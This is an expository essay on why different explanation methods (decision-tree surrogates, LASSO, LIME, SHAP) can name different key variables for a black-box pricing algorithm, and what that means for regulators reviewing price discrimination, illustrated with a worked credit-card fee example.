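# Why explanations of a black-box pricing algorithm disagree about its key variables, and what that means for legal review

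## How a regulator looks inside a pricing algorithm, and where the answers diverge

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets the price of a product or service. Some follow rules written by a person, such as a surcharge for weekend travel. Others learn from the seller's records of past customers, which include what the seller knew about each customer, what they bought and what they paid. The program finds patterns in these records and uses them to set prices for new customers. Two people who apply for the same credit card at the same time may then get different fees. Economists call this price discrimination, whether or not it is unfair to anyone.

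A learned program may combine hundreds of facts about a customer using a very large number of numerical weights, none of which means much alone. Such a program is a black box because people can see what goes in and what price comes out, but cannot trace the steps between. Oren Bar-Gill, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, told Harvard Magazine (*Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers*, 2024) that even the programmers may not know how such an algorithm arrives at its prices, and that it is unclear whether anyone can make it transparent.

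Bar-Gill worries about personalised pricing when customers pay more because they have misjudged what they are buying. "Fine-tuning of the price is not necessarily bad," he told Harvard Magazine, since a price that follows what people can afford, or how much they value the product, lets more of them buy it. *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) defines algorithmic harm as the exploitation of consumers' behavioural biases or lack of information. In a summary for the Oxford law faculty's blog, Bar-Gill and colleagues argue that treating customers differently generally helps them when they are well informed and rational, and often harms them when they are not. They also expect algorithms in consumer markets to reduce discrimination by race and sex more often than they increase it, so they want regulators to look beyond race and sex to prices that exploit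 ignorance and behavioural bias.

That makes the regulator's job harder. A customer file may well record sex, but it doesn't record what the customer fails to understand. A reviewer who suspects that a seller is charging people for their mistakes has to identify which other characteristics affect the price and infer it from those.

### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

A reviewer who cannot read a pricing algorithm can still approximate it with a simpler model. She invents thousands of customers, has the algorithm price each one, and fits the simple model to the results. Computer scientists call the algorithm the teacher and the simple model the student. The invented customers and their prices make up a pseudo-sample. Because the student is fitted only to the teacher's prices, it contains no separate information about what a customer costs to serve or whether the price was fair.

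The measure of success is fidelity, or how closely the student reproduces the teacher's outputs. For prices, a natural way to measure it is the share of the variance in the teacher's prices that the student accounts for. A perfect copy scores 100%, and a student that gives everyone the average price scores zero.

A 2022 draft of the paper by Bar-Gill and his co-authors set out two of what they call transparency protocols, which are prescribed procedures for finding the variables that most affect a black box's decisions. The variables a protocol finds are called the key decision variables.

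One protocol looks for the best decision tree with three layers. A decision tree sorts customers by yes-or-no questions. Every customer starts with the same question, and each answer determines the next one. After three answers, the customer is in one of eight groups, each with a single predicted price. A full three-layer tree has seven questions, few enough for a person to take in at a glance, and the characteristics used in those questions are the key decision variables. With fifty yes-or-no characteristics to choose from, there are about 637 billion ways to fill the seven places (fifty choices for the first layer, forty-nine for each of the two places in the second, and forty-eight for each of the four in the third). The best tree is the one whose prices are closest to the teacher's, but other trees may be almost as close.

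Building a tree to imitate a black-box model is a technique older than the concern about pricing algorithms. *Single Tree Approximation*, a tutorial, shows the output of trepan, a program that builds a tree from a neural network's predictions, using a network that works on medical data. Every question in a tree divides the sample, so questions near the bottom rest on far fewer cases than the one at the top. Trepan compensates by generating artificial cases for each branch before it chooses the next question. In the tutorial's example, the result of a resting electrocardiogram is at the top of the tree, with sex and cholesterol further down. The tutorial concludes that the network itself "first focuses on" the electrocardiogram, but the exercise shows only that a tree with that question at the top imitates the network well, and the network may have no first step.

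The other protocol uses a linear model, in which every characteristic adds a fixed surcharge or discount to a base price. Ordinary fitting would give almost every characteristic some small surcharge, and a list of two hundred key variables is no use to anyone. LASSO (the least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) shortens the list by putting a cost on surcharges. It chooses them so as to minimise

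½ × (average squared error) + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the surcharges),

where λ is a penalty that the reviewer sets. A characteristic keeps its surcharge only if the gain in fit is worth the penalty. The surcharges of the rest fall to exactly zero, and whatever survives is the list of key decision variables. A higher λ gives a shorter list and a looser fit.

### What the list is for

The reviewer first checks the list for suspicious characteristics, meaning variables whose influence on the price seems explicable only as a stand-in for race, sex, ignorance or bias. There is no need to look further if an insurer's prices depend mainly on the age and value of the car, but if they depend on how late at night the customer filled in the form, the reviewer should ask why. A second, simpler check is whether a characteristic that the law protects, such as sex, is itself on the list.

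The draft also considers two further uses that bear directly on liability. One is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a firm from liability once it has met a stated condition, which here would be a list with nothing suspicious on it. The other is proof of knowledge. Many legal wrongs require that the defendant intended the harm or at least knew of it (mens rea), and a firm with a black box can truthfully say it did not know what its prices depended on. It can no longer say so once it has run a protocol and read the list. In their Oxford summary, Bar-Gill and colleagues present transparency as a way to meet this knowledge requirement, and also to trigger regulatory scrutiny and market reactions.

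All of these uses rely heavily on the list and assume there is only one. According to a footnote in the 2022 draft, there may be more than one, because different protocols can pick out different variables, and even within the tree protocol several three-layer trees may fit the teacher about equally well. If two trees fit equally well and only one of them contains a suspicious characteristic, then whether the firm faces an inquiry or gets a safe harbour depends on which tree the software happened to return.

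Bar-Gill and Sunstein have kept transparency among their remedies since then. The abstract of the 2023 paper calls it "both crucial and challenging". *Algorithmic Harm* (Bar-Gill and Sunstein, 2025) extends the analysis from consumers to workers, investors and voters, and devotes a chapter to a right to algorithmic transparency. Their reply to commentators on the book (Bar-Gill and Sunstein, 2026) addresses challenges to the feasibility of their preferred approaches.

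CEME's review *‘Algorithmic Harm’ by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein* reports that Bar-Gill and Sunstein think regulators could police pricing with algorithms of their own, partly because a few large technology firms and a small number of developers supply most of the pricing software in use. That concentration makes supervision cheaper, but it also means that one misleading list of key variables could misdescribe the prices of many sellers at once.

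### One fee, two explanations

A small example is enough to produce the trouble described in the footnote. Suppose that a card issuer's algorithm sets an annual fee, in dollars, of

fee = 100 + 10·S + 10·L.

S is 1 for a customer with low retirement savings and 0 for anyone else. L is 1 for a customer with a late payment on record and 0 for anyone else. Late payment is related to cost, since people who have paid late before are more likely to do it again. Low savings is suspicious because it can be a sign of present bias, the habit of giving too little weight to the future, and customers with that habit may pay little attention to charges that fall due later. We assume that once the issuer knows about late payments, savings do not help it predict cost any better, so the surcharge on S has no legitimate explanation.

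Half of all customers have low savings and half have a late payment. The correlation between the two is 0.8: 45% of customers have both, 45% have neither, 5% have only low savings, and 5% have only a late payment. The reviewer can see the algorithm's prices but not its formula. She fits the smallest possible decision tree to those prices, one with a single split.

If the tree splits customers by savings, its two predictions are the average fees of the two groups. Nine in ten customers with low savings also have a late payment, so their average fee is 100 + 10 + 9 = 119. Only one in ten of the other customers has a late payment, so their average is 101. A tree that splits customers by late payments instead predicts 119 and 101 by the same arithmetic.

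| Customer | Share | Actual fee | Tree on savings | Tree on late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low savings and late payment | 45% | 120 | 119 | 119 |
| Neither | 45% | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Low savings only | 5% | 110 | 119 | 101 |
| Late payment only | 5% | 110 | 101 | 119 |

Each tree is off by $1 for 90% of customers and by $9 for the rest, so its average squared error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. The variance of the fees is 90, so both trees explain 81/90 of it and have the same fidelity, 90%.

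To a lawyer, the two trees are very different. The tree on savings makes it look as though the issuer charges people eighteen dollars for having saved too little, which would give a reviewer reason to investigate. The tree on late payments looks like ordinary pricing for risk. A reviewer who saw it would end the review, and an issuer seeking a safe harbour would be glad to submit it. The fee is the same whichever tree the reviewer sees, and half of all customers still pay ten dollars for their low savings.

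Only ten of the eighteen dollars are the algorithm's surcharge for low savings. The other eight come from late payments. Low savings is a proxy for late payments, meaning that it carries information about them because the two are correlated, so a tree that leaves out late payments attributes most of their effect to savings. In the same way, the tree on late payments includes eight dollars of the savings surcharge. A proxy can appear on a list even when the algorithm doesn't use it. If the fee were 100 + 20·L, a tree on savings would still account for 64% of the variance, and a reviewer whose data lacked late payments would have no sign that savings was the wrong variable. The check for protected characteristics can go wrong in both directions for the same reason. Sex could appear on the list for an algorithm that never received it, or be missing from the list for one that did because a correlated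 purchase appeared instead.

For any correlation ρ between the two characteristics, the fidelity of either tree is (1 + ρ)/2. The variance of the fee is 50(1 + ρ). A tree on one characteristic predicts two fees that differ by 10(1 + ρ), and since each applies to half the customers, the variance of its predictions is 25(1 + ρ)². Dividing the second variance by the first gives (1 + ρ)/2. With no correlation, the two trees still tie, but each accounts for only half of the variance, and a reviewer who sees a fidelity of 50% knows that something is missing. At a correlation of 0.8, the fidelity is 90% and she has much less reason to keep looking. The equal surcharges cause the tie in this example, while a high correlation makes it harder to notice that each tree leaves out one of the two characteristics.

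The exact tie simplifies the example. If the surcharges were 11 for low savings and 9 for a late payment, the trees would reach about 92% and 88%, which is close enough for the choice between them to feel arbitrary. The limit of one question is also artificial. A tree with a second layer can split on both characteristics and reproduce every fee exactly, but either characteristic can come first, since both orders give the same four prices. A real protocol has seven places to fill and perhaps several hundred characteristics to choose from, many of them correlated, so the same scarcity arises on a larger scale.

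### Three kinds of disagreement

Two lists of key variables for one seller's prices can differ for reasons that have little to do with each other.

Two runs of the same method can disagree, even with the same algorithm and the same reviewer. Suppose the reviewer draws 1,000 artificial customers and gets 460 with both characteristics, 440 with neither, 60 with low savings only and 40 with a late payment only. The squared errors add up to 8,974 for the tree on savings and 8,960 for the tree on late payments, so the protocol returns the tree on late payments, even though its error is less than 0.2% lower. If the 60 and the 40 were swapped, the protocol would return the tree on savings. An issuer that does the testing itself could therefore repeat it until it got the tree it wanted.

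Methods can disagree with each other on identical data. Fitted to the card fee across the whole customer population with the penalty λ at 0.9, LASSO keeps both characteristics but gives each a surcharge of 8 instead of the true 10. As the penalty rises, the two surcharges shrink together until both reach zero at λ = 4.5. LASSO never keeps one and drops the other at any penalty, whereas the one-question tree can never keep both. This difference comes from what each kind of model can express, not from chance in the sample. Feature attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, score every input for its contribution to a price and add further candidate explanations.

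The algorithm itself can also change, because sellers retrain their programs as new data come in. Nine of the card issuer's customers in ten have both characteristics or neither, so the data give little basis for dividing the twenty dollars between the two. The next version might charge 100 + 20·S and the one after that 100 + 20·L, and those nine in ten would pay the same as before. But for the version that uses only savings, the tree on savings is a perfect copy and the tree on late payments reaches 64%, so the two trees no longer tie. A reviewer who reports late payments in one year and low savings in another may therefore have been right both times.

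A reviewer with two conflicting lists of key variables can find the cause by keeping a copy of the algorithm and changing one part of the test at a time. Any change in the list comes from the sampling if she reruns the same method on a new pseudo-sample, and from the method if she applies a different one to the same pseudo-sample. Without the archived copy, she cannot rule out that the seller retrained the algorithm between the two tests.

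### Five views of what to do

A reviewer who knows why explanations conflict must still decide what to put in her report. There are five competing views on what she should write, and they differ on whether there is any fact about which variables drive a price and on what an explanation must establish under the law.

Some researchers attribute the changing lists to sampling noise and would have the reviewer price many more artificial customers until the list stops changing. Others think methods that disagree are usually measuring different things, so the tree and the LASSO model could both be correct about the card fee. A third group would have the reviewer report the whole near-equal set, which is every model of a given kind whose fit is within a small tolerance of the best, so the issuer's file would contain both trees. Others would stop explaining black boxes after the fact and require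 sellers to use pricing rules simple enough to read. Still others start from the regulator's purpose. They would either design the explanation to detect the particular wrong she is looking for or test the prices instead, for instance by comparing the fees of customers who have the same payment record but different savings.

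## The view that repeated runs differ because of sampling noise, which more data removes

Giles Hooker, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, and several groups of co-authors have developed the most optimistic answer to unstable explanations. On their account, a reviewer who runs a tree protocol twice on one pricing algorithm gets two different trees because she invented a different set of customers each time. A polling firm also gets different results from different samples of voters, but it must pay for every interview. The reviewer can get prices for as many invented customers as she wants at almost no cost, so if the choice between two trees still depends on chance with a thousand customers, she can try a hundred thousand.

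In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) address this problem for decision trees used to explain a black box. They argue that an explanation "may be reasonably regarded as spurious" if it could have come out differently by chance while the prediction stayed the same. They make an exception for a firm that replaces its black box with the tree, because the tree then explains the prices it sets, however it was produced. But a tree that is meant to explain the black box has to come out the same when someone else repeats the procedure.

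The argument covers only one source of variation, which Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) call Monte Carlo variability in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*. They set aside the changes that come from retraining the teacher (the model being explained), which generating more artificial customers cannot reduce.

### How a tree chooses its questions

A program that fits a tree starts with the whole pseudo-sample and tries every possible question. A yes-or-no characteristic supplies one question, while a number such as income supplies one for every point at which the program could divide customers into a lower and a higher group. For each question, the program calculates the average price in each group and adds up the squared differences between the individual prices and their group's average. The question with the smallest total goes at the top of the tree. The program then repeats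 the search within each new group. Computer scientists call this search greedy because it picks the best question at each point without checking whether a slightly worse one would have led to a better tree overall.

Most of the experiments described below use teachers that sort cases into classes, such as malignant and benign, so there are no prices to average. The usual measure of scatter for classes is the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the classes. A group split evenly between two classes scores 0.5, a group split nine to one scores 0.18, and a group with a single class scores 0.

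A change at the top of the tree alters everything below it, because the program chooses each later question using only the customers who reached that branch. If the first question switches from savings to late payments, the two groups contain different people, so the next questions are based on different data. Chance also has more influence lower in the tree, where fewer customers remain.

*Approximation Trees* adds a test to each of these choices. The program draws a batch of artificial customers who belong in the group it is about to divide, and ranks the candidate questions. It then compares the leading question with each rival and estimates the probability that a fresh batch of the same size would put the rival ahead. The chance that a rerun would pick a different question is at most the sum of these probabilities. If the sum is below a threshold set by the user, the program accepts the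 leading question and moves on to the two new groups. Otherwise it draws more customers and tests again, dropping questions that are very unlikely to rank first.

The limit applies to each question separately, so the risk compounds over a whole tree. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker point out that with a 5% risk at each of 31 questions, the same tree would come back only about 20% of the time (0.95^31 ≈ 0.2). For the seven questions of a full three-layer tree, the figure is about 70%. A regulator who wants the whole tree to be reproducible therefore has to set a much stricter limit for each question.

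### How many artificial customers are enough

Zhou, Xu and Hooker compare whole students instead of single questions, so their method also works for students that are not trees. For two candidates, A and B, they calculate each one's loss on every artificial customer, such as the squared difference between its price and the teacher's. They then subtract A's loss from B's for each customer and average the results over all n customers to get d. If d is positive, A fits better.

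The differences for individual customers have a standard deviation of σ, so the average of n of them has a variance of σ²/n across pseudo-samples. If a second reviewer draws n new customers and finds a gap of d*, her result has the same variance as the first result, d. The difference between the two gaps therefore has a variance of 2σ²/n. Given the first result, the best forecast of d* is a normal distribution centred on d with that variance.

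The second reviewer will prefer B if d* falls below zero. To keep the risk of that below a chosen level, zero must lie at least Z standard deviations below d, where Z is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. In symbols, d must be at least Z × σ × √(2/n). Solving for n gives the smallest adequate sample:

n = 2Z²σ²/d².

With σ = 1 and a 5% risk, the reviewer needs about 541 artificial customers for a gap of 0.1, about 54,100 for a gap of 0.01, and about 5.4 million for a gap of 0.001. Each time the gap shrinks to a tenth, the sample has to grow a hundredfold. The number of rivals matters much less. If A has 99 equally close rivals and the reviewer divides her 5% risk evenly among them, she needs about four times as many customers as for one rival. A regulator who holds a copy of the algorithm can easily price 5.4 million customers, which she could not do by filling in the seller's online application form.

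Nobody knows d in advance, so the program estimates it and works in rounds. It starts with 1,000 artificial cases and a set of candidate students. When the students are trees, it fits 100 candidates, each to its own pseudo-sample. It treats trees as the same if they use the same characteristics in the same places, even if the exact dividing points differ, and keeps the best-fitting tree of each kind. If the leading candidate fails the test, the program enlarges the sample and starts again with new candidates.

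Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) warn in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that an ordinary test loses its guarantee when someone keeps adding data and stops at the first favourable result, because each look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. Their procedures for verifying the top-ranked characteristics in SHAP and LIME avoid this problem by either using a test that remains valid however often the user checks it or calculating the sample size needed for pairs that are hard to rank. A reviewer who priced more customers until her list stopped changing would not have this protection.

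### What the experiments found

Zhou, Xu and Hooker tried their method on two medical datasets. One describes 569 breast tumours by thirty measurements of their cell nuclei, and the other describes 961 masses from mammograms by their shape, margin and density and the patient's age. For each dataset they trained a random forest (many decision trees that vote on each case) to tell malignant from benign. They then kept the forest fixed and imitated it 100 times, changing only the artificial patients. The runs without stabilisation used 1,000 artificial patients each, and the stabilised runs could use up to 100,000.

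Their trees had three layers of questions, as in the protocol of Bar-Gill and his co-authors. They also tried simple formulas and falling rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules with the highest-risk group first. The table shows the share of the 100 runs that produced the most common structure.

| Student | Dataset | Without stabilisation | With stabilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Breast cancer | 11% | 94% |
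| Tree | Mammography | 44% | 100% |
| Rule list | Breast cancer | 33% | 100% |
| Rule list | Mammography | 21% | 94% |
| Formula | Breast cancer | 48% | 95% |
| Formula | Mammography | 66% | 83% |

These are large improvements. In five of the six cases, the same structure was most common before and after. The exception was the rule list for the mammography data. The list that was most common afterwards had appeared in only 19% of the small runs. It contained the same rules as the list that was most common before, but in a different order. A reviewer who ran a small test many times and took a majority vote would have chosen the wrong list.

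The two teacher models diagnose tumours rather than set prices. The trees for the breast cancer data rely heavily on the radius, perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, which are near-duplicates, since the radius of a round nucleus determines the other two. A doctor has little reason to care which of the three is at the top of a tree. But in a pricing algorithm, two characteristics can be almost as closely correlated and have completely different legal significance.

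The low percentages for unstabilised trees also exaggerate how much a regulator's list of key decision variables would change. Two trees count as different here if even one question is in a different position, but the list ignores order. In the mammography experiment, the four most common unstabilised trees accounted for 91 of the 100 runs and produce only two lists, which differ only in whether they include the age band from 30 to 45 or from 45 to 60. For breast cancer, three of the four most common trees use the same four measurements and the other adds a fifth, although those four trees cover only 24 of the runs.

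Results from the earlier method are more mixed. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker imitated random forests on eight datasets, 100 times each, with deeper trees of up to 31 questions. They compared their method with a simpler one that drew a single pseudo-sample, nine times the size of the original data, and used it for the whole tree. On five datasets, the simpler method produced 100 different trees in 100 runs. Their own method ran a test at each question and used up to 500,000 artificial cases to settle it. On four datasets, one tree accounted for 86, 86, 69 and 68 of the 100 runs. On the other four, the most common tree appeared only 13 to 30 times. These counts are stricter because trees counted as different even if only a dividing point changed.

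Tree depth is the main obstacle to stabilisation. When Zhou, Xu and Hooker allowed seven layers on the breast cancer data, stabilisation seemed to add nothing. A seven-layer tree has up to 127 questions, and so many versions of it imitate the forest about equally well that the required sample becomes too large to compute. They advise keeping student trees simple. But a shallow tree has few places for correlated characteristics to share, so the trees a regulator can stabilise are also those most likely to leave a characteristic out.

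The same approach works for the other protocol's tool, LASSO, at least when the aim is to explain a single prediction. LIME generates artificial cases close to the one being explained and fits a small linear model to the teacher's outputs for them, often using LASSO to choose the characteristics. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one breast cancer case, generating 1,000 artificial cases and selecting five characteristics in each run. Only three characteristics were selected in every run. Their version tests each choice as LASSO adds characteristics one by one, and draws more cases if the two leading candidates are too close to tell apart.

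They also tried a harder case, a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs (25 hospital measurements at 24 points in time). To compare two runs, they divided the number of inputs both runs chose by the number either chose, so identical choices score 1. For the first input chosen, ordinary LIME averaged 0.37 for one patient and 0.31 for another, while the stabilised version scored 1 for both. For the top five inputs, the stabilised version scored 1 and 0.78. But they warn that a small linear model may approximate such a network poorly, in which case the reader gets the same unsuitable explanation every time.

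### What happens as the sample grows without limit

Experiments can show that trees usually stabilize with more data, but they can't prove that trees must. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Lu and Lee, 2025) proves that they do under three conditions: there is a single best place to split, the artificial cases are drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values, and the program uses the greedy search.

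The proof relies on what happens as cases fill the range more densely. One of them falls closer to the best dividing point, and the scatter that the program measures in the sample approaches the true scatter. If only one point minimises the true scatter, the program's choice must approach that point. Lu and Lee calculate that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a characteristic that runs from 0 to 100, 1,501 artificial cases would place the dividing point within about 0.1 in either direction, with 95% confidence.

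Lu and Lee's theorem is of limited help to a reviewer because they average the teacher's output over all characteristics except one before the proof begins. The theorem therefore covers where to divide customers by income once income has been selected for a split. It doesn't cover whether income or another characteristic is selected, which determines the variables on the list.

One program refits each question about 100 times on new simulated samples, counts how often each characteristic is selected, and uses the most frequent one. In a test with nine questions, the same characteristic was selected every time for eight of them and 97% of the time for the ninth. That test had only two characteristics to choose from, whereas a pricing algorithm may have several hundred. The program also returns a single characteristic whether the count was 97 to 3 or 52 to 48, so a reviewer would need to see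 the counts.

### Ties and narrow wins

The condition that there is a single best split excludes the hardest case, in which two splits are equally good. The two trees for the card fee fit the prices equally well in the whole population, so the search will choose each in half the runs at any sample size. Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, call this split oscillation and suggest that users can detect it by running the search many times and looking at the distribution of the results.

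Lu and Lee (2025) reply that exact ties rarely happen in practice, and that a tie just means the two splits are equivalent, so "selecting either of them is reasonable". That is a good answer for someone who wants predictions, but it fails for a regulator if one split would start an investigation and the other would end it. Exact ties probably are rare, but a near-tie has the same effect whenever breaking it requires a larger sample than anyone can collect.

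For that reason, all three of Hooker's stabilising methods cap the sample. When the program reaches the cap, it returns whichever candidate is ahead, so chance can again affect the choice. With σ = 1 and a 5% risk, a cap of 100,000 can separate two students only if their gap is at least 0.0074. Zhou, Xu and Hooker accept that the cap can undermine stability and present it as a trade-off with computing time. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker found that choosing some questions for a depression questionnaire could need 500,000 artificial patients, although the original data came from only 836 real ones. They suggest starting from a shorter list of candidate questions. A regulator could also require the program to report every choice it made at the cap, so that the reviewer knows which parts of the tree remain unsettled.

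Suppose the sample is large enough that every run selects the same tree. Reproducibility alone is easy to achieve, since anyone can get the same tree from the same thousand customers by fixing the starting point of the software's random number generator. But a tree that passes Hooker's tests is very probably the best-fitting candidate for the whole artificial population, and a card issuer can no longer repeat the test until it gets the tree it wants.

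But the best-fitting tree may fit only slightly better than the next. If ten cents of the card fee moves from the late-payment surcharge to the low-savings surcharge, making them $9.90 and $10.10, the tree on savings has a fidelity of 90.2%, against 89.8% for the tree on late payments. With 1,000 artificial customers, the tree on savings already fits better in practically every run. A reviewer would report low savings with strong statistical support. If the ten cents had moved the other way, she would have reported late payments just as confidently.

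The reviewer also cannot tell from fidelity whether her tree is stable. In the journal version of the 2018 paper, also titled *Approximation trees*, raising the cap made the trees more reproducible but did not change their accuracy or their fidelity to the teacher. A reviewer can therefore stabilise her tree without losing accuracy or fidelity, but the stable tree imitates the teacher no better than the unstable ones did.

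*φ-Table* (December 2025), a study of SHAP, similarly found that a stable ranking of characteristics can produce an explanation that fits the model less well. Rankings from as few as 50 cases already agreed closely with a reference ranking from up to 600. The ranking was also stable on a bicycle dataset, but the simple explanation that used the top-ranked characteristics matched the model less closely there than on several other datasets.

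Zhou, Hooker and Wang call stability the most important property of any explanation technique. A regulator would do better to treat it as a minimum, since an explanation that changes with the random draw is useless as evidence, and a stable one may still depend on a ten-cent gap between the winner and its rivals. The test already calculates that gap, so her report can state it, which is a step towards reporting the near-equal set.

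### Which customers to invent

The formula for the sample size applies only after someone has chosen the population of artificial customers. That choice can determine which tree is selected, however many customers the reviewer draws.

Suppose an algorithm charges $10 extra for a characteristic that half of all customers have and $12 extra for an unrelated one that only 5% have. If the reviewer's artificial customers resemble the real ones, the first characteristic accounts for about 25 units of variance in the price and the second for about 7, so a one-question tree splits on the first. If she instead gives each characteristic to half of her artificial customers, the figures are 25 and 36, and the tree splits on the second. More data would not change either result, so two reviewers who differ only in how they generate artificial customers could use a million each and still submit different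 lists of key variables.

Hooker and his co-authors usually start from real records and add a little random noise to each, which roughly preserves the correlations between characteristics. Zhou, Xu and Hooker also tried drawing every characteristic independently. With independent draws, stabilisation worked better for three-layer trees but similarly or slightly worse for deeper ones. They explain that independent draws explore more combinations, which makes it easier to tell student trees apart, but some of the differences may concern combinations that hardly ever occur.

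If the reviewer drew savings and late payments independently, each tree for the card fee would show the true ten-dollar surcharge, and she could tell from the tree's low fidelity that it was incomplete. But she would be testing the algorithm largely on kinds of people who are rare among the issuer's customers, and a learned program may behave erratically where it had few real cases to learn from.

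The even sampling in Lu and Lee's theorem goes further in the same direction. Lu and Lee applied their method to models that predict house prices in Boston, the closest any of these experiments comes to pricing. For one model, two branches of the tree contained no real houses. For another, the tree showed that a house with seven or more rooms in a poorer neighbourhood could cost less than a smaller one in a richer neighbourhood, but only 1.2% of the real observations were in that branch. To address this, they print the share of real observations next to each branch and give little weight to branches that have hardly any. A regulator could easily do the same, provided the seller hands over its customer records along with the algorithm.

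*Approximation trees* argues that people should be free to choose the population because some want an explanation to cover every possible case, while others want it to concentrate on a particular patient. In its experiment on two invented functions, adding noise to the data produced more stable trees, and a closer match to the teacher, than resampling the original records. That supports smoothing as a technique, but the regulator still has to decide whether to test what the seller's actual customers pay or what the algorithm would charge anyone who might apply. If the seller does the testing, the seller should not make that decision, because it could try several populations and submit the most convenient stable tree.

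A dishonest seller could also design its algorithm to deceive LIME. Zhou, Hooker and Wang mention research in which a classifier detects the artificial cases that LIME generates and uses this to hide its bias. A pricing algorithm could similarly quote harmless prices to artificial customers and its actual prices to real ones. Zhou and colleagues treat this attack as separate from instability, and generating more artificial customers of the same kind would not stop it. One defence they cite is generating more realistic cases, which are harder to detect.

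## The view that the methods answer different questions

A larger pseudo-sample can make one method's results consistent, but it can't make two methods agree if they measure different things. Several research groups think many conflicts between methods arise this way. If one method points to low savings and another to late payments, both may be right because they answer different questions. The remedy is to settle on the question before running any method.

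Suppose the issuer retrains its algorithm and the card fee becomes 100 + 20·S, so that low savings adds $20 and a late payment adds nothing. Half of all customers still have each characteristic, and the correlation is still 0.8. The average fee is $110, and a customer with both characteristics pays $120. Depending on the method, low savings contributes $20, $10 or $6 to that customer's fee, and all three figures are arithmetically correct.

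### What each method computes

The tree in the transparency protocol is what *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls a surrogate. It is global because it covers all customers at once. With the new fee, a tree with a single split, on savings, predicts every price correctly. But a global tree can leave out a large surcharge that few customers pay, because it accounts for little of the variance in prices.

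LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one price at a time. It fits its small linear model to artificial variants of one customer, gives more weight to those that resemble the real customer, and reports the coefficients. According to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the standard software sorts numbers such as income into quartiles, so a coefficient describes the effect of being in an income band, not of earning one more dollar. For the customer with both characteristics, variants with low savings are charged $20 more than those without, and late payments make no difference. Leaving aside the LASSO penalty, LIME's coefficients are therefore 20 for low savings and 0 for late payments.

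SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) also explains one price, but it starts from the average price and divides up the gap. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Imagine that the reviewer learns the customer's characteristics one at a time and revises the fee she expects after each. A characteristic's credit is the change in the expected fee when she learns it, averaged over every order in which she could learn them:

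credit of i = (1/M!) × the sum, over all M! orders, of [v(K and i) − v(K)].

M is the number of characteristics, K is the set of characteristics she knows before learning i, and v is the fee she expects given what she knows. The credits add up exactly to the gap between the customer's fee and the average fee, but LIME's coefficients may not. Half of all customers pay the $20 surcharge for low savings, so the average fee already includes $10 of it, leaving only the other $10 to explain.

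Twenty characteristics can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. KernelSHAP, the version that works on any black box, therefore samples groups of characteristics and fits a weighted linear model to the results. When a group lacks a characteristic, the program fills it in from a background sample of other people. The choice of background sample affects the answer, and the sample can be small. Patel (2026) used 40 people in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*.

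Permutation importance again measures a variable's effect across the whole population. The program shuffles one column of the customer file, such as the savings records, among the customers and measures how much worse the algorithm then performs. A price, unlike a forecast, has no correct answer to compare with, so the reviewer would instead measure how far the fees move. Shuffling savings changes the fee by $20 for half of the customers, which gives an average squared change of 200. Shuffling late payments changes no fees. The shuffle also leaves half of the customers with exactly one of the two characteristics, compared with one in ten real customers.

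### One customer, two Shapley values

The definition of SHAP doesn't specify how the reviewer should form her expectations. Suppose she knows only that the customer has a late payment. Nine in ten such customers also have low savings, so she could expect a fee of 100 + 20 × 0.9 = $118. Or she could treat the late payment as uninformative about savings, draw savings from the whole population, and expect $110. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use "observational" for the first calculation, which keeps the correlations between variables, and "interventional" for the second, which breaks them.

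With two characteristics, there are only two orders to average. If the reviewer breaks the correlation, learning about savings raises the expected fee by $10 in either order, and learning about the late payment never changes it, so savings gets a credit of $10 and the late payment gets $0.

If she keeps the correlation, the order matters. When savings comes first, it raises the expected fee from 110 to 120 and the late payment adds nothing. When the late payment comes first, it raises the expected fee from 110 to 118 and savings adds only 2. Averaging the two orders gives savings (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and the late payment (0 + 8)/2 = 4, although the algorithm never uses late payments. For a customer with low savings and a clean record, savings gets 14 and the clean record gets −4, which wrongly suggests that the algorithm gives a discount for a clean record.

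Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, made the same point with a simpler case. Their algorithm has two inputs that are always equal. It copies the first and ignores the second, but each still gets half the credit when the calculation keeps the correlation. They argue that breaking the correlation is right because an explanation describes how the inputs affect the output inside the computer. For example, a reviewer can change the entry for late payments in a test file without implying anything about the customer's real savings. The original 2017 paper on SHAP defined the method with correlations kept and broke them only as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that this approximation is the right method.

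Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and had hypothetical applicants try to improve their chances by changing their highest-ranked characteristics to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations, because the other version sometimes led applicants to change characteristics the model hardly used. But in a simulation based on leukaemia patients, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the version that keeps correlations found more of the 40. Spreading credit over related genes helps a biologist, who wants to learn about the biology rather than the model.

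A regulator who wants to know what the issuer charges for is in the same position as the loan applicant. The table shows both calculations for a customer with low savings and a late payment, under three algorithms that each charge the customer $120.

| Fee | Credits with the correlation broken (savings, late payment) | Credits with the correlation kept (savings, late payment) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 + 20·S | 10, 0 | 6, 4 |
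| 100 + 10·S + 10·L | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 100 + 20·L | 0, 10 | 4, 6 |

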